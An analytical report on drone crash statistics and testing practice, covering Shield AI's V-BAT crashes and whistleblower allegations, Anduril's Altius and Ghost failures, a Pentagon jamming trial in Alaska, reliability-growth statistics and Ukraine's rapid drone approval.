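*Drone crashes and severed fingers*, a Reuters investigation by Jeans, drew on interviews with 21 former employees, industry executives and investors, and on a whistleblower complaint, a lawsuit and company presentations. The count of more than 50 crashes covers drones lost in testing or training from the company's internal fleet of about 200 upgraded V-BATs. Shield AI did not comment on these crashes, but said that customers had experienced only ten operational mishaps since it upgraded the drone in early 2025, and that V-BATs had flown 18,000 hours since 2019.

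The reply doesn't contradict the sources, because the customers' drones and the company's own are separate fleets. The internal fleet is also likely to crash more, because engineers test new software on it and beginners learn to fly on it, whereas a navy mostly flies a version that others have already debugged. Shield AI said operational mishaps are common for a drone like the V-BAT.

The total of more than 50 crashes depends on two anonymous people, but there is other evidence for some of them. Jeans saw two videos of a V-BAT crash-landing on a runway in Portugal in September 2025, during a NATO-led event meant to show off uncrewed systems. In February 2026 Shield AI announced that it was pausing flights for several weeks to find the causes of a run of crashes. One of them had started a grass fire in Texas that burned more than 40 acres, according to fire records and emergency crews. This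 evidence confirms that the company had a crash problem serious enough to stop flying, but it doesn't confirm the total of more than 50.

The two fleets are also hard to separate. Shield AI flies some V-BATs for the Navy with its own drones and crews. If one of those crashed at sea, someone could honestly count it in either fleet's total or in neither. The crash in Portugal is hard to classify for the same reason, because it happened in front of military guests. Shield AI also didn't define "operational mishap". The term might cover damage as minor as a bent landing leg, or it might leave out any drone that a customer lost in training.

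### The missing hours

A crash rate for the internal fleet requires the hours that it flew in those 18 months, but Shield AI has published only one figure for hours, and it covers all the years since 2019. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the company's own fleet flew all 18,000 hours in the last 18 months:

50 ÷ 18,000 × 1,000 = 2.8 crashes per 1,000 hours

That would be one destroyed drone per 360 hours, or per 30 flights of 12 hours. Some of the 18,000 hours were flown before 2025 or by customers, so the relevant total should be smaller and the real rate higher. That makes 2.8 a lower bound, provided the two sources have the number of destroyed drones right and the 18,000 hours include test and training flights. The hours must also run to the end of the 18 months, not just to the date of an older brochure, and they must not be an underestimate, which a company defending its safety record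 has no reason to give.

The condition about test flights is the weakest. Shield AI cited the 18,000 hours to support its claim that the V-BAT is "operationally proven", so it may have counted only operational flights. In that case the internal fleet's hours are unknown. They could exceed 18,000, but only if the 200 drones averaged more than 90 hours each.

The customers' ten mishaps have no denominator either. Assume that V-BATs have flown 10,000 hours since the upgrade and that the two counts cover the same period. The rates then depend entirely on who did the flying, as these invented examples show:

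| Hours flown by the company | Hours flown by customers | Company crashes per 1,000 hours | Customer mishaps per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 25 | 1.3 |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 6.3 | 5 |
| 9,500 | 500 | 5.3 | 20 |

In the first row, the V-BAT is a decent drone whose maker tests it hard. In the second, the upgraded drone fails almost as often with customers as with the engineers. In the third, it does much worse in customers' hands. All three rows fit every number Reuters and Shield AI have published. Ten mishaps is also a small count, so even if customers did fly 8,000 hours, the 95% confidence interval for their mishap rate would run from about 0.6 to 2.3 per 1,000 hours.

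Customers might reasonably object to publishing their flying hours, because a navy's hours reveal how closely it is watching something. A single worldwide total for all customers would hide this and still provide the denominator for an accident rate. The internal fleet's hours have less military value, although they would interest a competitor.

The sources compared crashes with the number of drones. More than 50 out of about 200 is a quarter of the fleet in 18 months, or roughly 17% a year. At the price Reuters gives, the lost drones were worth about $50 million. The loss rate per drone is useful for accounting, but it doesn't show whether the drones are prone to crashing or just fly a lot.

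The website Live in the Future divided the 50 crashes by all 18,000 hours and wrongly presented the result, 278 per 100,000 hours, as the rate at which Shield AI destroys V-BATs. It then compared this with a rate of 1.61 for the MQ-9 Reaper, a much larger American drone, and credited that figure to the Congressional Research Service. The crashes come from one fleet over 18 months, but the hours cover every V-BAT over seven years. The rate of 278 is too low for the company's fleet if the 18,000 hours include test flights, and too high for customers' drones if customers have flown more than 3,600 hours since early 2025. The comparison also sets V-BAT losses in testing and training against the Reaper's record over its whole service life.

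A perfect test result doesn't settle the matter either. According to the investor-research site Sacra, the upgraded V-BAT met 100% of its key requirements in a four-day operational test aboard the Coast Guard cutter Midgett in July 2025. Four days contain 96 hours. If one V-BAT had been in the air for all of them, and the crash rate were 2.8 per 1,000 hours, the chance of finishing without a crash would be

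e^(−0.0028 × 96) = 0.76

or about 76%. At 10 crashes per 1,000 hours it would still be 38%. The Coast Guard learned from those four days whether the drone could do the job on a ship. It needed a far longer test to learn how many drones it would lose in a year.

### A Cessna and two injured hands

Some dangerous failures don't destroy a drone, so crash counts leave them out. In July 2025 Shield AI was testing detect-and-avoid, a function that is supposed to make the drone notice other aircraft and steer clear of them. Two employees, with the young son of one of them on board, flew near a V-BAT in a Cessna, a small propeller plane, to see whether the drone would react. It failed to detect them, and they had to turn away to avoid a possible collision, according to two people who spoke to Jeans.

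The problem with this developmental test was how the company ran it. The drone's failure itself gave engineers useful information. In such tests, the aircraft can fly at different heights so that a missed detection doesn't endanger anyone. Here, safety depended on the crew's own evasive turn, and they had a child on board. In a table of crashes per 1,000 hours, the flight would still count as about an hour without an accident.

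In April 2024 a V-BAT's propeller partially amputated three fingers of a US Navy sailor who was helping the drone to land, according to DroneXL (2026). Shield AI then fitted new landing gear, put warning stickers near the propeller and changed the drone so that nobody had to help it launch or land. Ryan Tseng told Forbes in 2025 that the aircraft was "just a radically better airplane". On 12 May 2026, during a company training exercise on a boat off Texas, a V-BAT's propeller caught the hand of a Romanian Navy official. She lost two fingers and fractured a third. Surgeons operated twice to reattach the fingers, but her condition worsened and she was still in hospital on 25 May.

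Shield AI said that "a violation of established safety procedures", not a product defect, had caused the Romanian injury, but it did not disclose which procedure. Romania's defence ministry said it was premature to assign fault while it was still investigating, and kept its $30 million contract for the drone. The company may well be right about the procedure, but the redesign was supposed to remove the reason for anyone to be near the propeller, and someone was still near it. Injuries per flight hour are a poor measure of this danger, because the propeller endangers people on deck during launch, landing and handling. Two injuries in 500 landings would be much more alarming than two in 50,000, but Shield AI hasn't published the number of landings.

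### The whistleblower's allegations

Jacob Miller, a former Shield AI product manager, alleges that the company hid the V-BAT's failings from the militaries that were buying it. In May 2026 he filed a whistleblower complaint with the US Department of Labor's Office of Administrative Law Judges. On 28 May he also sued the company in a federal court in Texas (Brewer, 2026, *Shield AI Worker Alleges Data Fraud, 'Sexual Violence' By Exec*). The lawsuit alleges safety problems, sexual harassment by a senior manager, and retaliation.

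In the Labor Department complaint, Miller says that Shield AI falsified or deleted data in its mishap reports, the internal reviews that follow each crash, to "create a falsely favorable narrative" about the drone. The company allegedly used the altered data to help win contracts with Naval Air Systems Command, which buys the US Navy's aircraft, and with Greece, Japan, Norway, Taiwan and Ukraine. Miller also says that a person piloted the V-BAT by hand in one test while the company assured the Greek military that the software was flying it.

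Shield AI said that the claims "lack merit" and that it would defend itself vigorously, but declined to discuss details because of the litigation. Ukraine declined to comment to Reuters on the alleged use of altered data, and neither the other militaries nor Naval Air Systems Command answered. News reports since June have not mentioned a ruling in either case, so the claims remain one former employee's allegations.

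Miller was in a position to know about the mishap reports. According to Claims Journal (2026), he sat on the Mishap Review Board, which oversees the company's investigations of crashes and injuries, and his lawsuit alleges that Shield AI removed him after he complained about aircraft safety. Two other people described the Cessna incident to Reuters, which gives his account some independent support, though his version is harsher. He alleges that the flight was unauthorised, that the evasive turn injured the child, and that the company refused to report the incident and then promoted the pilot. According to Jeans's sources, at least three employees who had raised safety concerns were fired or left within 18 months.

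There are also reasons for caution. Miller has a financial interest in the outcome, and accounts of his departure differ. Reuters reports his allegation that the company fired him, while Claims Journal reports that it put him on leave in December 2025 and, citing his lawyers, that he left the following spring. Shield AI also hired the law firm Littler Mendelson to investigate claims of a hostile workplace and concerns about air safety. This suggests that the company may not have meant to ignore its critics, but nobody outside knows what the lawyers found.

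If the allegation about mishap reports is true, it casts more doubt on the recorded causes of crashes than on their number. Dozens of employees notice when a drone is gone, but a few people can quietly change "engine failure" to "pilot error" in a report. A buyer who reads the altered report will retrain the pilots and keep the engine. The Greek allegation, if true, means the software was credited with a human pilot's success. A court with access to the original files could probably settle both disputes, because flight logs normally record whether the autopilot or a person was in control.

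### What the armed forces record

The American military has a system for counting accidents, but most V-BAT crashes fall outside the best-documented part of it. The system sorts mishaps into classes by the cost of the damage or the severity of the injuries, whichever gives the higher class. The cost thresholds below took effect in October 2019, and the Pentagon raises them from time to time.

| Class | Damage | Injury |
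|---|---|---|
| A | $2.5 million or more, or a destroyed aircraft (except drones in Groups 1 to 3) | Death or permanent total disability |
| B | $600,000 to under $2.5 million | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital |
| C | $60,000 to under $600,000 | At least a day off work after the day of the accident |
| D | $25,000 to under $60,000 | Minor injuries that don't fit a higher class |

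The Pentagon divides drones into five groups by weight, altitude and speed. Any crash that destroys a crewed aircraft or a large drone is Class A, even if the aircraft was old and cheap. The V-BAT belongs to Group 3, so its crashes are classed only by cost and injuries. If the Marines wreck a V-BAT they own, which costs about $1 million, that is a Class B mishap. Losing a drone at the average price in Ukraine's 2026 budget, about €3,300, would cost too little to reach Class D. An American unit could lose more than 600 of these drones, which together would cost as much as the Class A threshold, without any loss reaching one of these four classes on cost.

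Sorting crashes by cost is a sensible way to ration investigators' time. But when cheap and expensive drones share software, the same fault would cause a minor loss in one and a Class A mishap in the other, so cost is a poor guide to how much investigators can learn from a crash.

Most of the 50 crashes would not appear in military statistics, however expensive the damage. The rules cover damage to military property and harm that military activities cause to others, and a company that crashes its own drone on its own test flight causes neither. The sailor's injury in 2024 could qualify as Class B, because losing part of a finger can count as a permanent partial disability. The Romanian official's injury is harder to classify because it happened to a foreign officer on a company exercise.

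The public can learn much more about an expensive drone such as the MQ-9 Reaper. For each major type of aircraft, the Air Force Safety Center publishes the number of Class A and Class B mishaps, the number of aircraft destroyed, the hours flown and the rates per 100,000 hours. Because the tables give both the counts and the hours for each year, readers can notice if the rate falls only because the Air Force has changed how it flies. The tables leave out aircraft lost to direct enemy action. The Class A rate is also normally higher than the rate of destruction, because a Class A mishap may only require an expensive repair.

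The Air Force also publishes reports on individual Class A crashes, which typically reconstruct the flight, give the cost and state the probable cause. The public can therefore often learn the details of a crash. *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026), for example, describes how a remote crew flew a Reaper without power for nearly ten minutes before a forced landing. A separate safety investigation stays confidential so that witnesses and manufacturers can admit mistakes without fear of punishment or a lawsuit. That is a good reason for secrecy, and the Air Force can still publish the facts of the crash.

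This reporting can continue during a war. Navy data confirmed that an MQ-4C Triton, a large surveillance drone, crashed during the war with Iran, according to Axios' *Triton drone crash amid Iran war confirmed by Navy data* (2026). Makers can also be open about crashes. After a YFQ-42, a drone designed to fly alongside fighters, crashed in April 2026, the president of General Atomics' aircraft business attributed the crash to a newly designed autopilot, as Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reports. One conspicuous crash is easier to explain than 50 obscure ones, and outsiders still have to take the maker's word for the cause. But General Atomics named the component at fault, while Shield AI did not elaborate even on its customers' ten mishaps.

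### The V-BAT's flight controls in a $30 million jet

The V-BAT's record matters more because of Shield AI's next aircraft, the X-BAT, a jet-powered combat drone that is meant to take off vertically, fly alongside crewed fighters and cost about $30 million. A company presentation to the Indian government in April 2025 indicated that the X-BAT would use the same flight controls as the V-BAT, according to Jeans. Some causes of V-BAT crashes, such as a worn piston engine or a trainee's mistake, would have no bearing on a jet. A fault in the shared controls might carry over, and outsiders can't tell how many of the 50 crashes were caused by such a fault.

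Reuters asked the Pentagon whether this reliance on V-BAT technology worried it. A spokesperson replied that risk is inherent in developing technology, and called it a learning process essential to the department's mandate to "embrace risk, break things, and deliver capabilities at speed and scale".

This policy is defensible for a prototype without a pilot, since crashing a few drones early may be cheaper than years of analysis and the lost V-BATs had nobody on board. But it doesn't justify the incident involving the Cessna or the two injured hands. The Pentagon can also learn from a crash only if it gets an accurate account of the cause, and Miller alleges that Shield AI falsified those accounts. The spokesperson didn't say whether the department had examined the V-BAT's crashes before paying for the X-BAT.

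The Pentagon kept funding Shield AI. In August 2026 the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with technology start-ups, announced $50 million for the X-BAT. In October, Shield AI (2026) announced that the Navy had added $150 million to an existing agreement. Naval Today's *US Navy allocates $150M to advance X-BAT VTOL fighter* (2026) reports that the $150 million came from a Pentagon programme for making American weapons suitable for export. Shield AI matched both amounts, which brought the announced total to $400 million. In an April pitch deck that Reuters saw, the company had asked the Pentagon for $500 million towards four prototypes by 2029, at a total cost of $1.3 billion.

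The Navy may have seen flight hours and crash reports that the public hasn't, and concluded that the V-BAT's problems were ordinary or already fixed. It may also have decided that it needs a combat jet that can operate without a runway badly enough to accept those problems. Shield AI's own $200 million suggests that the company believes in the aircraft, but investors' money is weak evidence of how often the flight controls fail.

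The X-BAT has no flight record yet. In October, Naval Today still expected flight tests to begin before the end of the year. *X-BAT VTOL “Fighter” Drone Nears First Flight* (Newdick and Seck, 2026) reports that by 7 December Shield AI was running the engine in Kansas ahead of tethered tests and expected the first free flight in February or March 2027. Brandon Tseng told Newdick and Seck that he expected the tests to lead to changes in the software and perhaps the hardware, and he gave SpaceX's Starship as a model. SpaceX lost several Starships in test flights that the public could watch.

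## Anduril's Altius and the Alaska trial: does a crash in testing count?

Anduril says its Altius drone has flown more than 2,000 hours, but not how often it has crashed. The V-BAT's crash count, by contrast, is public without the matching flight hours. When two Altius crashes became public in November 2025, Anduril replied that it deliberately tests its drones until they fail and learns from each failure. That is a good argument if the drones then fail less often, and test records could show whether they do.

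Palmer Luckey founded Anduril in 2017. The company develops weapons before looking for government buyers. By late 2025, investors valued it at $30.5 billion. Its Altius is a winged drone that can launch from the ground, a ship or an aircraft. Depending on the model, it watches an area for hours or carries a warhead. The Ghost, a reconnaissance drone, looks like a miniature helicopter.

### Florida, Germany and Ukraine

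In November 2025 a military plane over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida released an Altius to test whether it could take flight and conduct surveillance. The drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. Shortly afterwards a second Altius spiralled to earth in a separate test. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* cites an Air Force test summary for both crashes. Air Force Special Operations Command confirmed that the demonstration took place but would not discuss it.

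Video of the German crash shows a Ghost X, the newer version of the Ghost, spinning out of control and coming down near soldiers. Reuters traced the footage to a US Army exercise at Hohenfels that began in January 2025. Anduril said a rotor problem had caused the crash and that the company had fixed it. An Army spokesperson praised the drone's performance but said units wanted improvements, particularly in how it manages power in extreme cold.

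The accounts from Ukraine rely mostly on unnamed sources. Four of them told Reuters that the first Ghosts struggled against Russian jamming and frustrated the soldiers who used them. One with direct knowledge of the matter said Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could derail a flight plan. Two sources said Anduril had also sent about 100 Altius drones in 2023. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) reports that Ukrainian users dropped the Altius in 2024.

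Anduril has conceded part of this. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* describes a blog post in which the company acknowledged that both drones struggled early in the war, when jamming cut many drones' hit rates to 10 to 15%. It isn't clear whether that range includes Anduril's own drones. The company said it then redesigned the Ghost with Ukrainian feedback, and that the Ghost X later met new performance standards in Ukraine and in US government jamming tests.

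The report that users gave up on the Altius is harder to assess. Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment on Anduril's equipment, citing secrecy laws. Britain's defence ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian navy was satisfied with a later delivery of "advanced" Altius drones. Both accounts can be true, because one unit may have abandoned an early version while another likes its successor. The ministry also had some reason to report that the navy was satisfied, since a British-led fund had paid £30 million for the later drones.

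### The case for crashing early

Anduril's spokesperson called the incidents "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests, but the company wrote in the blog post that "we do fail … a lot". It said that more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites. The Daily Wire's *Crashed drones from defense startup highlight American ingenuity not failure* quotes Anduril as testing "five days a week, nearly 52 weeks a year". The company also said that 13 Army units flew the Ghost X for more than 1,200 hours in a year and praised its reliability.

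The reasoning behind this is sound. A fault on a test range destroys one drone, while the same fault in a war can ruin the mission and kill the soldiers relying on it. Crash counts also make companies that test a lot look worse. Suppose one maker flies 1,000 tests and crashes 50 times, while another flies ten and crashes twice. The first has more embarrassing videos, but its crash rate is 5%, compared with 20% for the second. If a prototype never fails, its tests may be too easy.

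Anduril quoted the view that a weapon that is 85% right and available today is better than a perfect one that arrives too late. This is often true for a country at war, provided the buyer knows roughly where the weapon falls short.

Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, offered a less persuasive defence. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Anduril CEO*, that established contractors were "gonna fight dirty" and compared the criticism with what SpaceX once faced. The Air Force wrote the test summary, though competitors may have encouraged the stories. Albergotti thought a company was doing very well if the worst complaint about it was that its products sometimes fail in testing.

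Anduril had described the Altius as battle-ready and had been sending drones to Ukraine for years, so the crashes can't be excused simply as failures of a prototype. On the day of the Eglin demonstration, the Pentagon announced another Altius purchase worth up to $50 million. If the two drones that crashed were the same as those in service, the crashes are evidence about the drones in service, but if Anduril was trying out a new way of dropping them from a plane, they are weak evidence about an Altius that soldiers launch from the ground. The published accounts don't make clear which was the case.

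The numbers in Anduril's reply don't show how often its drones crash either. The thousands of yearly tests cover the whole company, which also makes rocket motors, uncrewed boats and command software, so dividing Altius crashes by them wouldn't give a crash rate for the Altius. The 2,000 hours are for the Altius, but they combine tests, demonstrations and deployments, and Anduril didn't give the results. Crashes per hour is also a poor measure for a drone that can fail in the first seconds after release. Crashes per sortie would be a better one, and one Army brigade flew the Ghost X on nearly 400 sorties, but Anduril didn't publish the number of crashes. It said instead that the brigade "performed 300 percent more effectively" than units without the drone, but effectiveness can mean many things besides reliability.

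Anduril gave much the same answer when a rocket motor exploded on a test stand in Mississippi in June 2026. It called the blast routine, while insiders described a programme behind schedule, according to The Next Web's *A rocket motor blew up at Anduril’s Mississippi test site* (2026). Rocket motors do explode in development, so the company may well be right, but any company could say "we are learning" after any failure, whether or not it was learning.

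### Measuring whether a drone is improving

Engineers have had a way to measure this since the 1960s. James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed that when a team keeps repairing the causes of failures, the total number of failures tends to follow a simple curve. Larry Crow later turned the pattern into a statistical model for the US Army:

N(t) = λt^β

Here N(t) is the expected number of failures by time t, and λ sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if the exponent β equals 1, falls if β is below 1, and rises if β is above 1.

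Take an invented drone with 10 crashes by 100 flight hours and 20 by 400 hours. The hours have quadrupled and the crashes have only doubled, so 4^β = 2, which gives β = 0.5. Putting the first pair of numbers back into the formula gives λ = 1. The current crash rate is the slope of the curve:

λβt^(β−1) = 0.5 ÷ √400 = 0.025 crashes per hour

That is one crash per 40 hours. The average over the whole series is 20 crashes in 400 hours, or one per 20, which makes the drone look twice as likely to crash as it now is. This is the best mathematical support for Anduril's position, because including old crashes can give a misleading rate even when everyone counts them correctly.

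The same curve also shows how slowly reliability can grow:

| Flight hours | Crashes so far | Average over all hours | Current rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | One per 10 hours | One per 20 hours |
| 400 | 20 | One per 20 hours | One per 40 hours |
| 2,500 | 50 | One per 50 hours | One per 100 hours |
| 10,000 | 100 | One per 100 hours | One per 200 hours |

At β = 0.5, the crash rate halves each time the total hours quadruple. By 2,000 hours, the total Anduril gives for the Altius, the invented drone would have crashed about 45 times and would still be crashing once every 89 hours. A drone that started equally badly and never improved would have crashed 200 times. Readers can't tell these two cases apart from the hours alone, because they also need the number of crashes.

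An apparent trend can also be luck. If the invented drone had not improved at all, the chance of ten or more of its 20 crashes falling in the first quarter of the hours would be about 1.4%, so the improvement is probably real. If it had crashed only twice by 100 hours and four times by 400, β would again be 0.5, but luck alone would put at least two of the four crashes in the first quarter about 26% of the time. The two crashes at Eglin can't show a trend in either direction.

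Another weakness of the model is that it assumes the tests stay about equally hard. If engineers really do push a drone further each month, β can climb above 1 even as the drone improves. β also falls if they switch to calm days and easy targets, even though nobody has repaired anything. A company that tests to the point of failure could avoid this problem by flying the same benchmark mission every few weeks and plotting only those flights.

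### Showing that a fault is gone

Anduril's examples of quick repairs are limited evidence that the repairs worked. During one Altius trial, checks at a separate site revealed a software fault that made the launch tube recoil dangerously. The company paused the demonstration and fixed the fault, and "two days later, Altius flew successfully", as Chomsky quotes it. Pausing was the right decision, but if a fault spoils one launch in five, the next launch will succeed 80% of the time even if the engineers changed nothing. To rule out such luck at 95% confidence, they would need 14 successful launches in a row, or 59 for a fault that appears once in 20 launches.

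Engineers can show that a fix works with fewer launches if they can reproduce the fault at will. If the old software makes the tube recoil every time under certain settings and the new software never does, a handful of trials is convincing. So the record has to include how the engineers established the cause, not just that they found it.

A useful failure log lists every flight, including the successful ones. For each failure, it gives the hours flown, the hardware and software version, the conditions, the cause and the evidence for it, and the change the engineers made. It also records how that change performed in later flights under the same conditions, and which drones in service received it. Taiwan's army, for example, told Reuters that it had received 131 Anduril drones in 2025, and a fix made at the factory doesn't help drones already delivered until someone installs it on them.

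Anduril has a decent reason not to publish such a log, because an enemy could learn from it which kinds of jamming work. The company could still show it to buyers in confidence. It could also fairly safely publish the number of failures whose cause it had already declared fixed. A number near zero would support the "fail early" argument.

In June 2026 Taiwan's army fired the Altius-600M, an armed version of the Altius, at targets at sea for the first time. ETtoday's *陸軍天馬操演Altius-600M無人機首度對海打擊 命中率100％* (2026) repeats the military news agency's claim of a 100% hit rate but doesn't give the number of shots. *Taiwanese Forces Deploy American-made Attack Drones Against Maritime Targets* (Lariosa, 2026) reports that at least three launchers with four drones each were at the drill. If the army fired twelve drones and all hit, the result would support a hit rate of at least 78% at 95% confidence,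 but if it fired only two, that lower bound would fall to 22%.

The army also fired other types of drone at land targets that day. The Liberty Times' *南北同步進行無人機實彈射擊* (2026) reports that more than 90% of firings across both sites went smoothly, but some munitions missed or did not explode. It does not identify the drones at fault. The army's commander, Lu Kun-hsiu, told his officers that he wasn't worried about failure and wanted them to find and overcome problems. In September an Altius hit a target ship in a larger drill, according to Yam News' *賴清德視導九鵬三軍聯合實彈射擊* (2026). Because soldiers took part, these firings were closer to operational testing than a first drop from a plane. None of the reports mentions jamming, though, which had troubled the Altius in Ukraine.

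### Four days in Alaska

In late June 2025, a Defense News reporter watched strike drones fail under jamming, which outsiders seldom get to see. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) was testing the drones on a dirt range near Fort Wainwright, Alaska, for a project called Artemis, which sought cheap, long-range drones that could hit a target and keep working while their signals were jammed. Congress had provided about $16 million for the project. DIU considered 165 proposals in just over four months, according to its *Four companies selected to provide long range one way unmanned platforms*.

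It hired two American drone makers, AV (formerly AeroVironment) and Dragoon, and two American software companies, Swan and Auterion, each with a Ukrainian partner whose name is secret. Defense News' *Jammed and confused Alaska trial shows pitfalls of fielding US drones* (2025) reports that only AV and Dragoon came to Alaska for Artemis. The Ukrainian partners flew at home, where a Russian attack had destroyed one partner's factory. Defense News' *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine like conditions for drone testing* (2025) adds that five companies took part in the Alaska event, including those that brought prototype radios, and that most had never flown their systems outside a laboratory.

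The drones had to find a target, track it and hit it with some accuracy while soldiers of the Army's 11th Airborne Division jammed their navigation and communications. On the second day AV's prototype, which navigates without satellites, repeatedly failed to find its target and then crashed into a hill. Dragoon's Sender drone flew past its target the same day, hit the ground and burned. By the end both drones were striking closer to their targets, but neither had done well under jamming. The radios did somewhat better. The official in charge found some successful, some promising and some not ready, according to Defense Daily's *Electronic Warfare Testing Demonstrating Warfighters Need Options For Drone Communications*.

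Trent Emeneker, who leads several of DIU's autonomy projects, said the results were "not what I would have hoped for". He would not name a cause before his team had analysed the data, because the effects of jamming and software bugs are hard to separate. But he concluded that the United States is "really far behind" and lacks the drones it would need if war began tomorrow. Four days of testing two prototypes is weak evidence about a whole industry. Still, Emeneker had no motive to make the Artemis drones look bad, since he had been trying for months to find a military service willing to buy them and had hoped the trial would help.

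DIU's team wanted to see how the companies reacted to failure and whether they could come back the next day with something better. DIU did not regard the crashes themselves as a scandal. Anduril's argument applies fully to this trial because it was a developmental test.

The jamming was a bigger problem. Much of the division's equipment was more than 20 years old and designed for Iraq and Afghanistan, and on the first day it had less effect than DIU wanted. It worked better against satellite navigation than against the drones' control links, so by the end of the second day the soldiers had shifted their focus to navigation and were getting better results. Success against these jammers would have proved little about how a drone would perform against a modern enemy, whose equipment can shift frequencies and avoid detection. Failure is more informative, because a drone that gets lost under weak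 jamming is unlikely to cope with strong jamming.

The progress over the four days is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The companies were adjusting their systems, the crews were getting practice, and the soldiers were changing what they jammed, so a growth curve fitted to those flights would reflect all three changes at once.

Auterion (2025), part of one of the Ukrainian partnerships, announced in October that it had completed the Artemis project with a drone that can fly up to 1,000 miles. Government evaluators signed off after "operational flight tests in Ukraine", according to the company statement in Euromaidan Press' *Co-built and tested with Ukraine, Shahed-like American drone readies for mass production* (2025). The tests covered ground launches and navigation with and without GPS. Ukraine is a more demanding place to test than Alaska, but outsiders can learn as little about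 the hit rate from this sign-off as from the Bundeswehr's approval of its test shots with live warheads.

### From the range to the front

AV also makes the Switchblade, the strike drone whose limited early testing left it unprepared for the jamming in Ukraine. Steckler notes that the Pentagon fielded it quickly by its own standards, under a programme called Replicator. He gives no hit rates for it, but an invented example shows how an honest test can go wrong in this way.

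Suppose a drone hits 90% of its targets without jamming and 30% with it. On a range where one flight in ten faces jamming, it will hit

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%

of the time. At a front where eight flights in ten face jamming, the same calculation gives 42%. The drone is the same in both places. A buyer who has the two separate rates can work out what to expect at any front, simply by changing the weights. A buyer who has only the 84% can't. And if the testers never flew under jamming, there is no second rate to put into the formula.

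American testers skip jamming partly because it is hard to arrange. Jamming satellite navigation can disturb airliners and nearby towns, so a test needs approvals from the Federal Aviation Administration and the Federal Communications Commission. The best-equipped ranges are in heavy demand from large programmes, so smaller companies struggle to get in. The tests that do take place mostly use old threat systems, as the National Academies warned in a 2021 report quoted by Defense News. Emeneker's first choice for the Artemis trial was Ukraine, but political strain between Washington and Kyiv made approval unlikely. DIU has since set up a group to find better test sites. The U.S. Army's *11th Airborne Division Conducts Groundbreaking UAS Experimentation in Alaska* describes another jamming event, which the division held near Fort Greely with DIU and drone companies.

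A test range has to vary more than jamming. The Ghost's trouble in Ukraine also involved terrain, and the Ghost X had a weakness in extreme cold. Late June in Alaska has nearly 21 hours of daylight, which allows long working days but leaves little darkness to test in. Targets should sometimes move, hide or be decoys. The launch method also matters, as the Altius and the HX-2 both suggest, and so does whether a soldier or a company engineer operates the drone.

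Testers waste flights if they try these conditions one at a time. Suppose they have 40 flights to test the effects of jamming, dusk and decoys. They can fly all eight combinations of these conditions, including none of them, five times each. Then 20 flights have jamming and 20 don't, and both groups contain the same mix of light and decoys. The same is true of dusk and of decoys, so every flight counts in all three comparisons. If they instead flew ten flights in easy conditions and ten with each complication alone, each comparison would be only ten flights against ten, and matching the precision of the first plan would take 80 flights. Flying the combinations can also expose faults that appear only when two conditions coincide, which testing each condition alone would miss. For example, a drone might cope with hills and jamming separately but get lost when it meets both.

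Six conditions, each present or absent, give 64 combinations. Statisticians can choose 16 of them so that each condition is present in half the flights and evenly mixed with all the others. But testers then can't tell the effects of some pairs of conditions apart, so they keep some flights in reserve for the combinations where failures cluster. Such a plan shows where a drone is weak, but it doesn't prove 90% reliability in every combination. Designing it also takes specialists, and the Pentagon cut its testing office in 2025.

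The order of the flights should be random, so that one foggy morning doesn't affect every flight that uses decoys. The company also has to stop changing the software until the series is over, which is the opposite of the constant updating that Anduril is proud of. It can do both by updating the drone during development and then freezing the software for the test series. While engineers are still changing the drone, a crash is a point on the growth curve, and what matters is mainly whether the drone goes longer before the next one. Once they have settled on the version that soldiers will get, every crash counts against that version's reliability.

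## Ukraine: judging drones by their use at the front

Ukraine approves drones with little official testing and leaves soldiers to find out which ones work. Crews film their strikes, and units with more confirmed hits can order more drones. This system has given Ukraine an enormous record of what its drones destroy, but much less has been published about how often they fail.

### Approval in two weeks

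Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an uncrewed system. It can now do so in as little as two weeks, according to Steckler. The change began early in the full-scale war. Militarnyi's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine cleared 7 Ukrainian-made UAVs into operation* reports that the military approved seven drones in one month while Oleksii Reznikov was defence minister. Reznikov said the main check was whether a drone's technical characteristics met the military's needs. *Only five documents*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes how the government simplified the paperwork again in November 2023.

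Codification enters a product in the Ukrainian military's catalogue so that the armed forces can buy it. The current rules date from 2 March 2026, according to the law firm Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products*. Makers now approve their own technical specifications and no longer have to wait for the state to confirm that it needs the product. For drones, the maker's own quality certificate is enough for a purchase, with no further state oversight, as Ukraine's Ministry of Defence explained in *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*. The maker bears full responsibility for quality.

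Units can test a product by buying a few. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes the TFL-1, a small camera and computer that gives an ordinary drone terminal guidance. Velhan retells a Le Monde report on its first users in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*. One unit hit its targets in all of its first ten launches and ordered 30 more modules, and another brigade bought 100. At $50 to $100 each, the first ten modules cost at most $1,000, so if they had failed, the unit would have lost little money and could have tried a competitor. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," a soldier told Steckler. Ukraine had seven drone makers when the invasion began and now has more than 500, so units can usually find an alternative.

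Delay also kills soldiers, and by the end of a long test, the defences a drone was tested against may no longer exist. The FP-1, a Ukrainian long-range strike drone, appeared in late 2024 and apparently surprised Russian air defences. By June 2026 its success rate had fallen steeply and might have begun to recover, according to Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving*. If an 18-month approval process had started when the drone was introduced, it would have ended at about that time.

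This speed leaves soldiers with some faulty drones. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian team that flew FPV drones, small attack drones whose pilots wear goggles showing the view from the drone's camera. Jajcay (2025) wrote in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* that a quarter of the drones had a technical fault that kept them from taking off. The most common faults were in the radio receiver or the video transmitter, and crews usually discovered them only while preparing for launch.

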